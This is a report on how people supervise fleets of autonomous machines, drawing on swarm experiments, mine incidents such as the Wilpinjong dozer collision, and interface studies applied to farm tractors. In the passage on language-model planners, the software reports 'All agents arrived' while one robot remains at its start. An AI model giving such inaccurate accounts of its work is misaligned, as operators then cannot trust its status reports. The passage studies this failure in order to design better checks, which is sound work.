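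Walker and colleagues also had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots in a search for colored targets after ten minutes of training. In one condition, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the results took another ten to appear on the screen. With these delays, people gave about 18 commands on average, compared with 28 when there was no delay, and the robots stayed better connected to each other. But people found only 16.7 targets on average instead of 19.9. The delay made people wait, which helped keep the swarm together, but it also left them working from old information.

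When the screen predicted where the robots would be, people found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the number found with no delay. They still gave only about 19 commands. The experiment supports the idea that swarms need time to settle, but it doesn't show that waiting longer always helps. Frequent commands gave operators more control over where the swarm went, and some used that control well.

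Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people learned to approximate the best moment to give a command, and that showing them how far the robots had come toward agreement could help. However, Li, Nam and colleagues note in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people's commands in that research still came too early almost every time. The novices in the tunnels made a similar mistake with one robot.

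Calculating the best moment for the operator to give the next command is possible but difficult. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests that the time since the last command and how closely the robots are keeping to their heading and to each other could give a usable estimate. A clock showing that time would be easy to add to a screen, but it would not show how long to wait.

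These results don't apply directly to ten tractors in separate fields, because the tractors don't adjust to each other. They may be more relevant to a warehouse, where changing the plan again while robots are still rerouting around a closed aisle could add to the congestion. The swarm experiments did not test this, however. The advice to wait applies only to helping or redirecting machines. An operator who sees someone in front of a moving truck should stop the truck at once.

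### How much practice helps

Practice improves performance, but it is unclear how much practice a beginner needs to match an expert. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people steered simulated swarms in online games, and those who played repeatedly finished faster. A third of participants played only once. People who found the games difficult may have been more likely to quit, so the gains among the rest could overstate how much a typical beginner would improve.

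In the tunnel experiment, some of the intermediates' knowledge of other robots seems to have carried over. The intermediates had never used the simulator, yet their help was more useful than the novices' and only marginally less useful than that of the experienced group, some of whom had used it for years. Perhaps they knew that robots often retry and recover, a fact that would be quick to teach. But people who study robotics may differ from novices in other ways, so a short course might not produce the same result.

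Evidence on beginners with several machines is much thinner. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) concluded that one person could supervise up to 15 drones, or control the missions and cameras of three. Figures of this kind are commonly quoted, but the supervision study used five reserve soldiers with four to seven years of experience operating military drones. The researchers chose experienced operators to get useful advice on the design, so the figure of 15 should not be used as a fleet size for beginners.

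People have to learn when to use software that recommends what to do, so it doesn't simply replace practice. Li and colleagues gave 11 people a planning aid that could choose the best sequence of maneuvers for a ten-robot swarm. They used it for only about a quarter of their plans, and as a group did no better than ten people without it. The aid could take eight seconds to respond, and sometimes produced routes that seemed to ignore obvious obstacles. The people who used it most found shorter routes, but they had also worked out better strategies for using it.

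### What mine controllers have to learn

Mine controllers usually need more experience than the novices in these experiments had. Job advertisements usually ask for experience in mining, in the role and with fleet software, according to Chirgwin's *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms* (2022). But controllers' formal training is often limited. Chirgwin observed seven Australian control rooms at four companies over six years and interviewed more than 100 people in the industry for *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021). Experienced controllers often waited two to three months for training on the software. Most training came from the manufacturer or from colleagues, who could teach only the functions they knew.

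None of the control rooms consistently had enough skilled controllers to cover breaks and training. Companies often refused to release controllers for courses to avoid losing production, which must have prolonged the shortage. Chirgwin was working at the control rooms at the time, so had unusually good access but was not an independent observer. The research also did not compare the safety records of controllers with more and less training. It is good evidence that mines struggle to find and train controllers, but it doesn't show how much training the job requires.

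Part of the difficulty comes from how mines have designed the job. Chirgwin counted an average of 232 tasks involved in running a mine's fleet system across the seven rooms. The controller was responsible for 52 of them, and nobody else for more than 17. Removing manual reports that the software could produce would leave a new controller with less to learn and do.

Australia introduced its first nationally recognized curriculum for mine controllers in 2020. Chirgwin, who helped write it, says the course avoided teaching any one manufacturer's system because it could soon be out of date or the student might never use it. The training center also lacked current equipment, so it was hard to reproduce the pressure of a real control room. Controllers who take a general course like this therefore still have to learn their own mine's machines at work.

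### Simpler machines and the remaining skills

Another approach is to design machines that need less skill from the operator. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people herded a swarm using a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog. They did better choosing from preset maneuvers than steering the helper themselves, and their results under manual steering depended more on how the swarm behaved. But participants also wanted to take over by hand when the swarm split. With that option, beginners could do the routine work with little training, but they would still need manual skill for rare situations, which they would have practiced least.

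Designers can also limit how much damage a mistaken command does. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall) simulated an operator who kept directing a swarm toward an attractive site without knowing that traps surrounded it. When the operator could only attract robots that passed nearby, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots. When the operator could also send out robots from the base and make them ignore other sites, the swarm lost at least 80%.

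The same limits would also restrict an operator who has information the robots lack. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes earlier research in which swarms needed human help among obstacles and narrow passages, but did worse when people controlled them too much. A farmer who knows that a low corner of a field has flooded needs enough control to keep the tractors out of it, even if their sensors show nothing wrong.

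None of this research establishes a minimum number of training hours. People in Walker's experiment could use the swarm controls after ten minutes, and Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had at most two hours of training. Those times were for learning a simulator, so they would be a poor basis for deciding when someone can supervise real tractors alone.

Before supervising alone, an operator should practice with recorded failures of the same kind of machine, including some where the right response is to wait. After each one, the operator should see what happened and what would have happened without help, because the novices' confidence did not reflect how well they did. Passing should depend on those results. The operator should also practice stopping the machines, and repeat the relevant exercises when a software update changes how they behave. No study has tested this as a complete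 program, but it addresses the mistakes the novices made.

Operators still need to know how to diagnose faults, however good the screen is. Porat and colleagues had experienced operators check five drones one at a time against a paper list, which took about five minutes per drone. When the operators had all the drones on one screen with automatic warnings, each check took two minutes, and they spotted most faults within about five seconds. They did equally well with ten drones. But they were no faster at finding the cause of a fault, which had taken an average of 13 minutes. Similarly, a tractor's app might report low hydraulic pressure in seconds, but the farmer would still have to work out whether a hose has burst or a sensor has failed.

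Chirgwin judges, from observation and interviews, that communication, emotional control and situation awareness are among the hardest skills to teach mine controllers. A manual or short course is unlikely to provide them. New controllers can develop some of them by working beside an experienced colleague. The first farmer in an area to buy driverless tractors may have to arrange something similar with the dealer, such as having a technician present for the first few days of planting.

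## Giving orders to the whole fleet

After the technician leaves, the farmer has to give the orders alone. If each order takes a minute to enter, sending 20 tractors to their rows one at a time takes 20 minutes, twice as long as sending ten. If the farmer instead draws the field once and the software divides it among the tractors, entering the order takes about as long for 20 tractors as for ten.

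Individual orders take even more work when machines can get in each other's way. A group of n machines contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 trucks on the same roads make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 make 190. Doubling the fleet would give an operator who had to keep the trucks apart by hand over four times as many pairs to check. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify the tasks people do with robots by how the operator's work grows with the number of robots.

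Group orders save the operator time only in giving orders. A tractor with a burst hose still needs individual attention, and a larger fleet has more of these problems.

### Four ways to direct a group

In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues distinguish four ways an operator can control a group: choosing a behavior, setting parameters, steering through a leader, or changing the environment. Changes to the environment need not be physical, since a line drawn on a digital map can keep robots out of an area as well as a fence can.

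| Method | Example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behavior | Till this field, or return to the chargers | Tractors and warehouse robots |
| Set parameters | Lower every truck's speed limit after rain | All three kinds of fleet |
| Steer a leader | Drive one orchard tractor while others follow it | Machines doing the same job close together |
| Change the environment | Draw a field boundary, or close a road or an aisle | All three, especially haul trucks |

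The last column is a judgement based on how these machines work, because most of the experiments used small simulated robots. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), for example, people used a tablet to mark map squares that the swarm should avoid, and swiped to guide robots near their finger. Marking squares is similar to a farmer drawing a wet corner on a field map. Swiping has no obvious use with haul trucks, which must stay in their lanes.

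Steering a leader is the hardest method to use on a work site. Haul trucks and warehouse robots have separate destinations, so making them follow one machine serves no purpose. Where following is useful, the operator has to drive the leader well, and the followers may repeat any mistake. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, participants reported less workload when they chose ready-made maneuvers than when they drove the helper robot themselves. The maneuvers were set relative to the outline of the whole swarm, so participants did not have to track each robot.

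*Fluidic Body* (2026) points out that most methods for commanding a group of machines let the operator specify a place to reach or a shape to hold. These commands don't specify how the machines should behave on the way, so a farmer also needs to set parameters such as speed and tillage depth.

Operators of trucks and warehouse robots also need to change orders while work is under way. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with four orders for doing this: add a job, cancel a job, change a job's priority or deadline, and move particular robots to a job. The software proposes which robots should work together, and the operator approves the teams. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 smaller ones. The researchers did not test the system on real robots, but its four orders closely match what a mine controller does when an excavator breaks down.

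Group orders give the operator less precise control, as *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) notes. *Human-Swarm Interaction*, by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, compared two ways for a person to direct simulated robots that were searching for targets. The person either selected a group of robots and commanded it, or placed a beacon that influenced any robot within range. According to *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, which summarizes the results, selecting groups worked best in complex surroundings, while in simple ones the robots did best with no human orders. An operator in an open field may therefore need little more than a boundary and a start button, whereas one in a crowded warehouse also needs a way to select a few robots and send them elsewhere.

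### Plays

The OFFSET commanders, who each directed about a hundred robots, relied mostly on plays, which are prepared group maneuvers that the operator selects and adjusts instead of commanding each machine. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor changes to it, according to Oregon State University.

To search a building, for instance, the commander could point to it on a virtual map and choose "Surveil". *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how the drones carried out this order. The "Surveil" play needed five drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Software called the dispatcher picked the nearest free drones with the right cameras, and each drone then searched its part of the building.

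The commander could change the default settings, draw a different search area, or choose vehicles by name or group label. Naming vehicles gave the commander more control but took longer, and Adams and colleagues associate it with higher workload.

Some orders, such as stopping a vehicle or sending it home, took effect as soon as the commander chose them from a menu. For others, the menu filled in the target or the vehicles. The commander could correct these details but had to start the play deliberately. Before longer missions, the team combined plays into phases and tried them in simulation. The commander then released each phase by pressing a virtual red button with a raised cover.

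Plays caused problems when they started too many machines at once. On November 16, 2021, the commander launched a plan meant to start all 91 vehicles at once. Many drones could not find a clear route and had to hover, draining batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Brown and Adams counted 31 new blockages at the start. Most blockages that day cleared within 30 seconds. For a longer one, the commander could nudge the drone to a different height, or stop it and give it another order.

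The commander normally gave drones time to free themselves. That day the commander stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving for the visitors, and was overloaded at times while entering the extra orders. Even someone who had helped build the system could be drawn into intervening early, much like the novices in the tunnel experiment.

Before the exercise, Brown and Adams ran 1,600 simulations of 60 drones to test whether launching them in waves 90 seconds apart would reduce congestion. For one set of buildings, two or three waves caused fewer blockages than one, four or six. Too many waves can cause trouble because drones from the first may return while later ones are still taking off. At Fort Campbell, the number of waves did not significantly affect the number of blockages, though drones spent less total time blocked with three waves than with one or six. Brown and Adams conclude that two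 waves "always reduced congestion", but the Fort Campbell results don't support a claim that strong.

The number of blockages can be misleading, because a drone that never leaves the launch area can't be blocked anywhere else. At Fort Campbell, drones parked two meters apart had fewer blockages than those parked farther apart, but spent more time blocked in total.

Ten tractors leaving through one gate, or a warehouse fleet leaving its chargers at the start of a shift, could cause a similar jam. Starting a few at a time makes sense, but the best number will depend on the site.

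### Spoken and typed orders

Plays limit the operator to maneuvers that somebody has prepared. With a language model, the operator can instead say or type what should happen, and the model turns it into a plan for the machines. This could particularly help a farmer who knows what the field needs but not how to use the control software.

In two studies, most orders succeeded, but difficult ones failed more often. *EduSim-LLM* (2026) describes a teaching platform on which beginners control simulated robots in ordinary language. The success rate fell as orders became more complex, to a low of 88.9%. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 100% for basic missions, 93% for those that needed more advanced code, and 87% for advanced missions. These rates depended on an expert's template, which put each request into a standard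 form. A manufacturer could supply such a template, though it would help less with requests that nobody had anticipated.

A plan can also be workable without doing what the operator asked. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the system in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) produced workable controls for 91.4% of orders, but controls that did what the person had asked for only 87.9%, so about one workable result in 26 was wrong. At that rate, a farmer who gave ten orders a day would get a wrong plan, with no error message, about every three days.

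Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, traced how such mistakes happen. They first gave 44 test orders to several language models, five times each, and checked the plans without running any robots. Five models small enough to run on a local computer passed between 70.0% and 87.3% of the time. The best result from a larger model, accessed over the internet, was 95.0%. These figures may be too high, because the checks covered only some of what each order required. For example, one test checked that a plan named the right robots but not that it sent them to the requested coordinates.

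The researchers then ran plans on 20 simulated robots. Three plans sent a second robot to collect a load that already had a carrier. In another case, the operator asked for a column, but the plan put the robots side by side. The software accepted the plan because its format was valid, and the robots carried it out.

In a third case, the software reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting position. The system had changed the plan partway through and dropped that robot from its arrival check. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), smaller models often made the opposite error, flying a drone to its target but not declaring the task finished. An operator therefore needs to see where the machines are as well as whether the software has marked the job as done.

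Tuzov and colleagues report that all 18 of their main simulation runs finished their tasks. This is not a success rate, because two earlier runs had stalled with one of five tasks unfinished, and the researchers replaced them after changing the software.

They also ran one mission from a fixed script with no language model. It took 204 simulated seconds on average, compared with 252 and 260 for two sets of runs with language models. The comparison is rough because the software versions differed, but a farmer who tills the same field every year probably gains little from describing the job again each time. A saved play would be more predictable, and typed orders would be more useful for unusual requests.

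Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but some orders are ambiguous. If a farmer with two fields north of the house types "till the north field", the software should ask which one. The plan format that Tuzov and colleagues used lets the model do this by returning no action and giving a reason for passing the decision back.

### What a preview can catch

Before the machines move, a preview shows the operator what they will do. It should make some of these errors easy to spot, such as robots standing side by side instead of in a column, or two robots heading for the same pallet. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically test multi-robot plans in simulation, which lets them find coordination errors before real robots move. But none of these studies measured how many bad plans an ordinary operator would notice. Someone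 who has approved 50 good previews may not look closely at the next one.

OFFSET provides better evidence that a simulation can predict real problems. After the exercise, Brown and Adams ran the November 16 plan 20 times in their simulator. Simulated blockages tended to occur at the same times as those on the real day, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most blockages lasted under 30 seconds, both in the simulator and on the real day.

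The simulation also predicted many blockages around one building where the real drones had none. In the exercise, mock enemy defenses had disabled drones near that building, so they never crowded around it, but the simulator did not include those defenses. A tractor preview based on last year's map would have the same weakness. It could show an efficient route that runs through a ditch dug over the winter.

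### When the map and the ground disagree

In August 2014, a driverless truck and a water cart collided during a night shift at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, describes the accident in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but the mine had not put up signs or marked the intersection on the ground.

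The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know that the truck was about to turn, and on realizing this tried to get out of its path. The truck detected the cart but was traveling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA lists the mine's inadequate process for planning and assigning roads in the control system as one of the causes. Somebody had released the loop for use before the mine marked the intersection or told people what it was for. A preview in the control room would not have revealed the problem, because the route was valid on the map.

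The map can also be wrong. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a case from May 2018 in which a mine changed the digital boundary for a driverless drilling rig so that it could move to another part of the site, but the new boundary was incorrect. The rig followed the map and drove past a line of correctly placed cones into an area where people were operating another drill. Workers saw it coming and called the controller, who stopped the rig about 15 meters from the staffed drill.

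Sometimes nobody tells the system that conditions on the site have changed. At the mine in the Jimblebar study, people in light vehicles had to lock a work area digitally to keep driverless trucks out. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite cases in which people forgot, or did not press the button properly, and trucks drove in. A safer design would lock the area automatically when a vehicle with a tracking device entered it, so people would only have to remember to unlock it.

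It is hard to tell how common setup errors are. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of driverless truck incidents in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. The largest group was 18 incidents in which a staffed vehicle entered the path reserved for a truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. The 2014 accident is one of the seven, but others involved drivers who misread their screens or misjudged the space, so not all 18 were setup errors.

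Setup errors are still a main hazard because one wrong line can misdirect every machine that uses the map, and the screen may look normal. The machines' sensors may be the only protection left, and they did not prevent the 2014 accident.

### An order for four tractors

A farmer can check for each of these errors before starting work. Suppose the farmer wants four driverless tractors to till a 300-acre field that last had a crop a year ago.

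The farmer opens the saved map, redraws the parts of the edge that have changed, and draws zones around a ditch, a power pole and a corner that is still wet. The boundary has to leave room for error. If the tractor's position could be wrong by one meter and the tool swings out three meters in a turn, the line should be at least four meters inside the fence.

Next, the farmer takes the map out to the field and checks that the dot showing the farmer's position matches the drawing at the gate, the ditch and the pole. The farmer also looks for anything missing from the map, such as a new washout, and for anything on the map that people nearby would not expect. If the tractors will turn on a track that other people use, the farmer puts up signs and tells everyone who might drive there, including the contractor due to spray the next field that afternoon.

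A preview isn't much use until then. The farmer selects the tillage play, sets the depth and speed, and watches the planned routes in fast motion. The preview might show two tractors turning in the same corner at the same moment, or all four queuing at the gate. A farmer who typed the order can also check whether the plan matches what they meant.

Before anything moves, the screen should show the order in plain words: the field, the tractors, the depth and speed, and the zones to avoid. Tuzov and colleagues recommend separate lists of the machines the operator requested, those in the plan, those left out and those that have arrived. If the farmer asked for four tractors and the plan contains three, the software should show the difference and wait for the farmer to accept it. A box that shows only "Start?" makes it too easy to tap yes out of habit.

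The farmer starts one tractor and watches it work along the edge and past the ditch. If it keeps to the right line, the farmer releases the other three a few minutes apart. If somebody later digs a trench or leaves a trailer in the field, the farmer stops the tractors working there, corrects the map and checks that part of the field again before restarting them.

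## What the screen should show

Once the four tractors are working, the farmer follows them mostly through a screen. Even a screen full of live pictures can leave out what the operator needs to know, as happened at an Australian coal mine in 2019.

### The Wilpinjong collision

The Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales used semi-autonomous bulldozers, each making repeated pushes along its own slot of ground. On May 27, 2019, three were working and a fourth was under maintenance. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), a trainee was controlling all three from a trailer while an experienced operator supervised. The regulator's preliminary release, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), lists one operator at the station and a trainer and trainee in the control center, which may explain why accounts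 differ.

A driver was operating an excavator in the same area, clearing loose material from the rock wall behind the slots and piling it into a ridge that separated the excavator from the dozers. After lunch, the driver told the trainee and trainer about the plan to clear loose rock and move south. Nobody discussed where each dozer was. The driver thought all three dozers had moved to the southern end, but DZ2003 was still in slot 16 in the north.

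The driver started along the wall at 1:30 p.m. The ridge ended at slot 16, and the excavator carried on past it. Meanwhile, the operator in the trailer was watching the second dozer when the third stopped pushing, and switched to the third to look for the fault.

At about 1:40, DZ2003 finished a push and reversed up slot 16 at about 7 km/h into the 120-tonne excavator. It shoved the excavator about 1.5 meters sideways, then hit it several more times as it kept moving toward its programmed position. The excavator's driver could not get through on the radio and had no other way to stop the dozer. DZ2003 stopped only after its tracks had slipped for five seconds, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The driver was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

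The main screen in the trailer showed four camera views from the dozer the operator had selected. A side panel showed two small views from each of the other dozers, including DZ2003. The regulator does not record whether the excavator was visible in either of DZ2003's views, so the reports don't establish that the operator overlooked it on the screen.

Neither the operator nor the dozers' software had the excavator's position. The mine had not fitted the excavator with the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled a second system that would have tracked it. Cameras overlooking the whole area might have helped, but nobody had reset them, and their picture shared a screen with other software.

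The NSW Resources Regulator also found causes outside the trailer. Inspections had missed the gap in the ridge, piles of earth blocked the driver's view of DZ2003, and not all workers had been trained in the latest procedures. The mine had two digital boundaries around the area, one to raise an alarm when a tracked vehicle crossed it and one to stop dozers from leaving, but neither could help because the excavator was already inside. The mine had earlier considered fitting collision avoidance to staffed machines but decided it was not reasonably practicable.

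After the accident, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that shares its position with the dozers. A dozer triggers an alert when it comes within 25 meters of the excavator's center and stops automatically at 20 meters. At 7 km/h, a dozer covers the five meters between those distances in about 2.6 seconds, so the operator has little time to act on the alert, and the automatic stop provides most of the protection. The system also stops a dozer if the excavator enters that dozer's slot.

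Everyone who enters the area now carries a device that can stop the dozers, and staffed machines must stay at least two slots away from an active one. The control room has a separate screen for the aerial view, which operators must check before they start.

### Why more cameras would not have been enough

The accident involved all three levels of situation awareness. The operator could not perceive the excavator's position because no map showed it. The operator had heard that it was going south, but had to connect its route with DZ2003's slot to understand what that meant. Someone who made that connection could have predicted the collision, since the dozer reversed toward the wall after every push.

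The station already had four large camera views and up to six small ones. More views would have helped only if the operator, who was busy with a fault on another dozer, had looked at the right one at the right moment, judged the distance to the excavator, and remembered that DZ2003 was about to reverse. A map showing both machines and the slot would have made this much easier, and an automatic stop works even when the operator isn't looking.

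### Video of a farm sprayer

Experiments at the University of Manitoba have tested how much video helps people supervise a farm machine. In *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, Panfilov (2017) had 17 people watch for faults on a simulated autonomous sprayer. One screen showed gauges, icons and a field map. In half the 24 trials, a second screen added recorded video from four cameras. Each trial lasted about two minutes and included five or six faults, such as a clogged nozzle or a spray boom at the wrong height.

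People gave correct answers for 93.3% of faults without video and 84.2% with it, so adding video more than doubled the error rate. Panfilov attributes this to the second screen drawing attention away from the gauges. Accuracy fell most for the smallest gauges, from 84.9% to 71.9%.

Panfilov also included faults that only the cameras showed, to imitate a failed sensor. People found 14.7% of these, and the 84.2% figure appears to leave them out. They noticed about a third of the clogged nozzles, but only 2.7% of the wrong boom heights and none of the times when the sprayer left its path.

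Even so, all 17 participants wanted video available, 14 of them only on demand. Most thought it had helped them find faults, so people's preferences are a poor way to judge whether a screen works.

Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, got the opposite result with 20 people who had never farmed. Each used two designs for about ten minutes. Both designs had a view of the field ahead and indicators that turned from green to red, but one also had video of the left and right booms on separate monitors. People correctly identified 150 of 160 faults (94%) with the boom video and 126 (79%) without it. They took about three seconds to respond with either design. On a standard usability scale, they rated the design with boom video 80 out of 100 and the other 64.

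Nunoo's statistical test treated all 320 answers as independent, although each person gave 16 of them, so the difference in accuracy is less certain than it appears.

Differences between the two tasks could explain much of the disagreement. Panfilov's participants faced a new fault about every 20 seconds, so they could easily miss one while watching the video. Nunoo's faced one about every 75 seconds and, after noticing it, had to pick the type of fault from a list. Video may therefore help people work out what is wrong once an indicator has alerted them, but distract them when they have to watch for faults. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Both also used only one machine, whereas a farmer with ten sprayers and three cameras on each would have 30 video feeds to watch.

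In Nunoo's experiment too, most people (75%) preferred to open the video when they needed it.

### Where to put the camera

When the farmer does open the video, the camera should give a clear view of the ground ahead. *The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness* (Folorunsho, 2021) compared nine camera positions, combining heights of 1.5, 1.75 and 2 meters with downward tilts of 20, 30 and 40 degrees. The 26 participants, including five experienced sprayer operators, watched pairs of clips and chose the view they preferred. They also rated how hard it was to spot and identify painted frisbees on the soil, from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest).

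The 30-degree tilt did best on both measures. People rated the difficulty of spotting frisbees at 1.2 on average with this tilt, compared with 1.8 at 20 degrees and 2.7 at 40.

The evidence on camera height is less clear. Folorunsho recommends 1.5 meters, but when both cameras were tilted at 30 degrees, 88% of participants preferred the view from 2 meters to the one from 1.5. The experiment also relied on people's ratings and did not count how many frisbees they spotted.

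The vehicle in the clips moved at only 5 km/h. The speed at which the ground scrolls down the screen (V) depends on the height of the picture (H), the speed of the machine (v) and the length of ground in view (d):

$$V = \frac{H \times v}{d}$$

If the camera shows ten meters of ground, an object stays in view for about seven seconds at 5 km/h but less than two at 20 km/h. A faster machine may need its camera angled closer to horizontal to show more of the ground ahead.

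### What attracts an operator's attention

An operator with several machines on the screen also has to decide which to look at. For *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 untrained people while each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two indoor robots. The robots did household tasks or searched a hallway, and the screen showed three camera views of each. People looked mostly at a few of the six views, and which ones varied with the person and the scene.

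The researchers then calculated an attraction score for each kind of robot activity, based on how often people's eyes moved from one robot to the other:

$$\text{attraction} = \frac{\text{share of eye movements to a robot doing the activity}}{\text{share of time spent on the activity}}$$

For example, if robots were idle 20% of the time but received only 10% of these eye movements while idle, idleness would score 0.5. Precise arm and gripper movements scored above 1, meaning they drew more attention than their duration would suggest. Driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant reported getting bored when a robot got stuck and regaining interest when it seemed to discover a new object.

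This is a problem for a fleet supervisor because the machine standing still may be the one that needs help. The evidence is limited, since participants had no faults to find and had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked. But it gives designers a reason to make stopped machines stand out.

The pilots in the FleetScape experiment used a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the buildings and drones, a flat map, and a list of each drone's status. Xu and colleagues paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display, and asked questions covering the three levels of situation awareness, such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

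| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The study's limit of five to ten drones looks high, because most of the drop in pilots' awareness of drone status had already happened by ten. The fall in points inspected per drone is less worrying than it seems. The buildings had only 532 points, so 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each. These results are all rough because only six pilots took part.

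The pilots understood the mission as a whole fairly well but lost track of individual drones. The 3D model may have helped them understand the overall mission, though the experiment did not compare it with an ordinary flat-screen version.

An earlier prototype zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots complained that this made it harder to keep track of the wider mission, so the researchers made the zoom gentler. The Wilpinjong station had a similar weakness, because selecting one dozer filled the main screen with its cameras and left the others with small pictures at the side.

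### Showing everything or only exceptions

A screen can show full details of every machine all the time, or only the machines that need attention. If it shows full details, the operator has to keep checking every machine. By the end of Panfilov's experiment, people typically looked at the gauges for five to seven seconds at a time. If checking one tractor takes that long, checking ten takes about a minute, and a fault that appears just after a check could go unseen until the next round. At Wilpinjong, the dozer had hit the excavator and stopped within 14 seconds.

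Showing only exceptions saves most of this effort. One FleetScape pilot described taking manual control only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. But the software can miss the most urgent problem, as it did at Wilpinjong. The third dozer had a fault and DZ2003 seemed to be working normally, so a screen showing only exceptions would have directed the operator to the wrong dozer. If the software had received the excavator's position, the screen could have put DZ2003 first.

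None of these experiments compared the two approaches directly. A reasonable compromise is to show every machine on the map as a small symbol, with details only for exceptions and the machine the operator selects. A farmer could then notice a tractor in the wrong corner of the field even if the software had raised no alert. The software must also avoid too many nuisance alarms, which are alerts that require no action from the recipient.

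### Showing what a machine may do next

A symbol on the map should show the machine's mode as well as its position. A mode error happens when someone thinks a machine is in one mode but it is actually in another. For example, a worker might walk up to a stopped tractor that is about to start again. The screen should distinguish at least four states:

- **Working:** The machine is doing its job and may move at any time.
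- **Waiting:** The machine has stopped but may continue by itself, for example when a truck ahead moves or the operator answers a question. The screen should show what it is waiting for.
- **Faulted:** The machine cannot continue its job until someone deals with a problem. It may still be able to move, so a fault does not make it safe to approach.
- **Safe to approach:** Someone has put the machine into a state in which neither it nor a remote command can start any movement, and the machine has confirmed this.

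A machine in any of these states may be standing still, so a speed of zero does not show whether someone can safely walk up to it. The screen also needs an "unknown" label for a machine that has lost its connection. Otherwise, it might keep showing "working" for a tractor that stopped ten minutes ago.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from the nozzle icons in Panfilov's study, which changed from a green circle to a red square when a nozzle clogged. People caught 96% to 97% of these faults, with or without the video, and did not need to look at the icons for long. But the icons had only two states, so the result doesn't show how well people would distinguish five. Changing the shape as well as the color helps people who cannot easily tell red from green.

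When a pilot took manual control of a drone in FleetScape, the drone's marker turned yellow on both the 3D model and the flat map, and "Manual" appeared in the status list and on the control panel. Showing the change in all four places should make it hard to miss, though the researchers did not test whether this prevented mistakes.

Someone walking toward a tractor may not have the operator's screen, so the tractor itself should show the same state, for example with a light and a written label.

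### A layout for a farmer

These findings suggest that a farmer supervising ten tractors from a tablet should see a map beside a short list of machines. Several parts of this layout are based on design judgment.

| What the screen shows | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every machine, worker and staffed vehicle on one map | The Wilpinjong accident and the mine's later changes; no experiment |
| Each machine's state as a word, color and shape | Panfilov's nozzle icons, tested with one machine |
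| Machines that need help at the top of the list | Design judgment, with weak support from Attune's finding on idle robots |
| Video only when the farmer opens it | Most people's preference in both sprayer experiments, which disagreed about whether video improved accuracy |
| The map and list still visible beside the video | FleetScape pilots' complaints about the early zoom |
| A forward camera tilted down about 30 degrees | Folorunsho's ratings at 5 km/h |
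| A sound for urgent problems | Design judgment; FleetScape had sounds but did not test them separately |
| The time of last contact, and "unknown" when the connection drops | Design judgment |
| "Safe to approach" only after the machine confirms it | Design judgment |

Suppose tractor 6 stops at a fallen branch. Its symbol changes from a green circle to an orange triangle, the tablet makes a sound, and the top line of the list reads "Tractor 6: waiting for your answer, possible obstacle, stopped 20 seconds ago." The farmer taps the line, and video from the front camera opens beside the map. The video shows the branch, and the map shows a hired worker walking toward the tractor from behind, out of the camera's view. If the video had filled the whole screen, the farmer might have told the tractor to continue around the branch without knowing the worker was there.

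A phone may not have room for the map, list and video together. The list could come first, since it shows which machine needs help, but the phone should display the map and a warning about anyone nearby before it lets the farmer restart a tractor. This is also a design judgment.

A dealer could test the layout using the method from the FleetScape experiment. The farmer would supervise a simulated fleet while the dealer occasionally hid the screen and asked which tractors had stopped, why, and which would probably need help next. A farmer who answers well with five tractors but poorly with ten should start with five, even if the software allows more.

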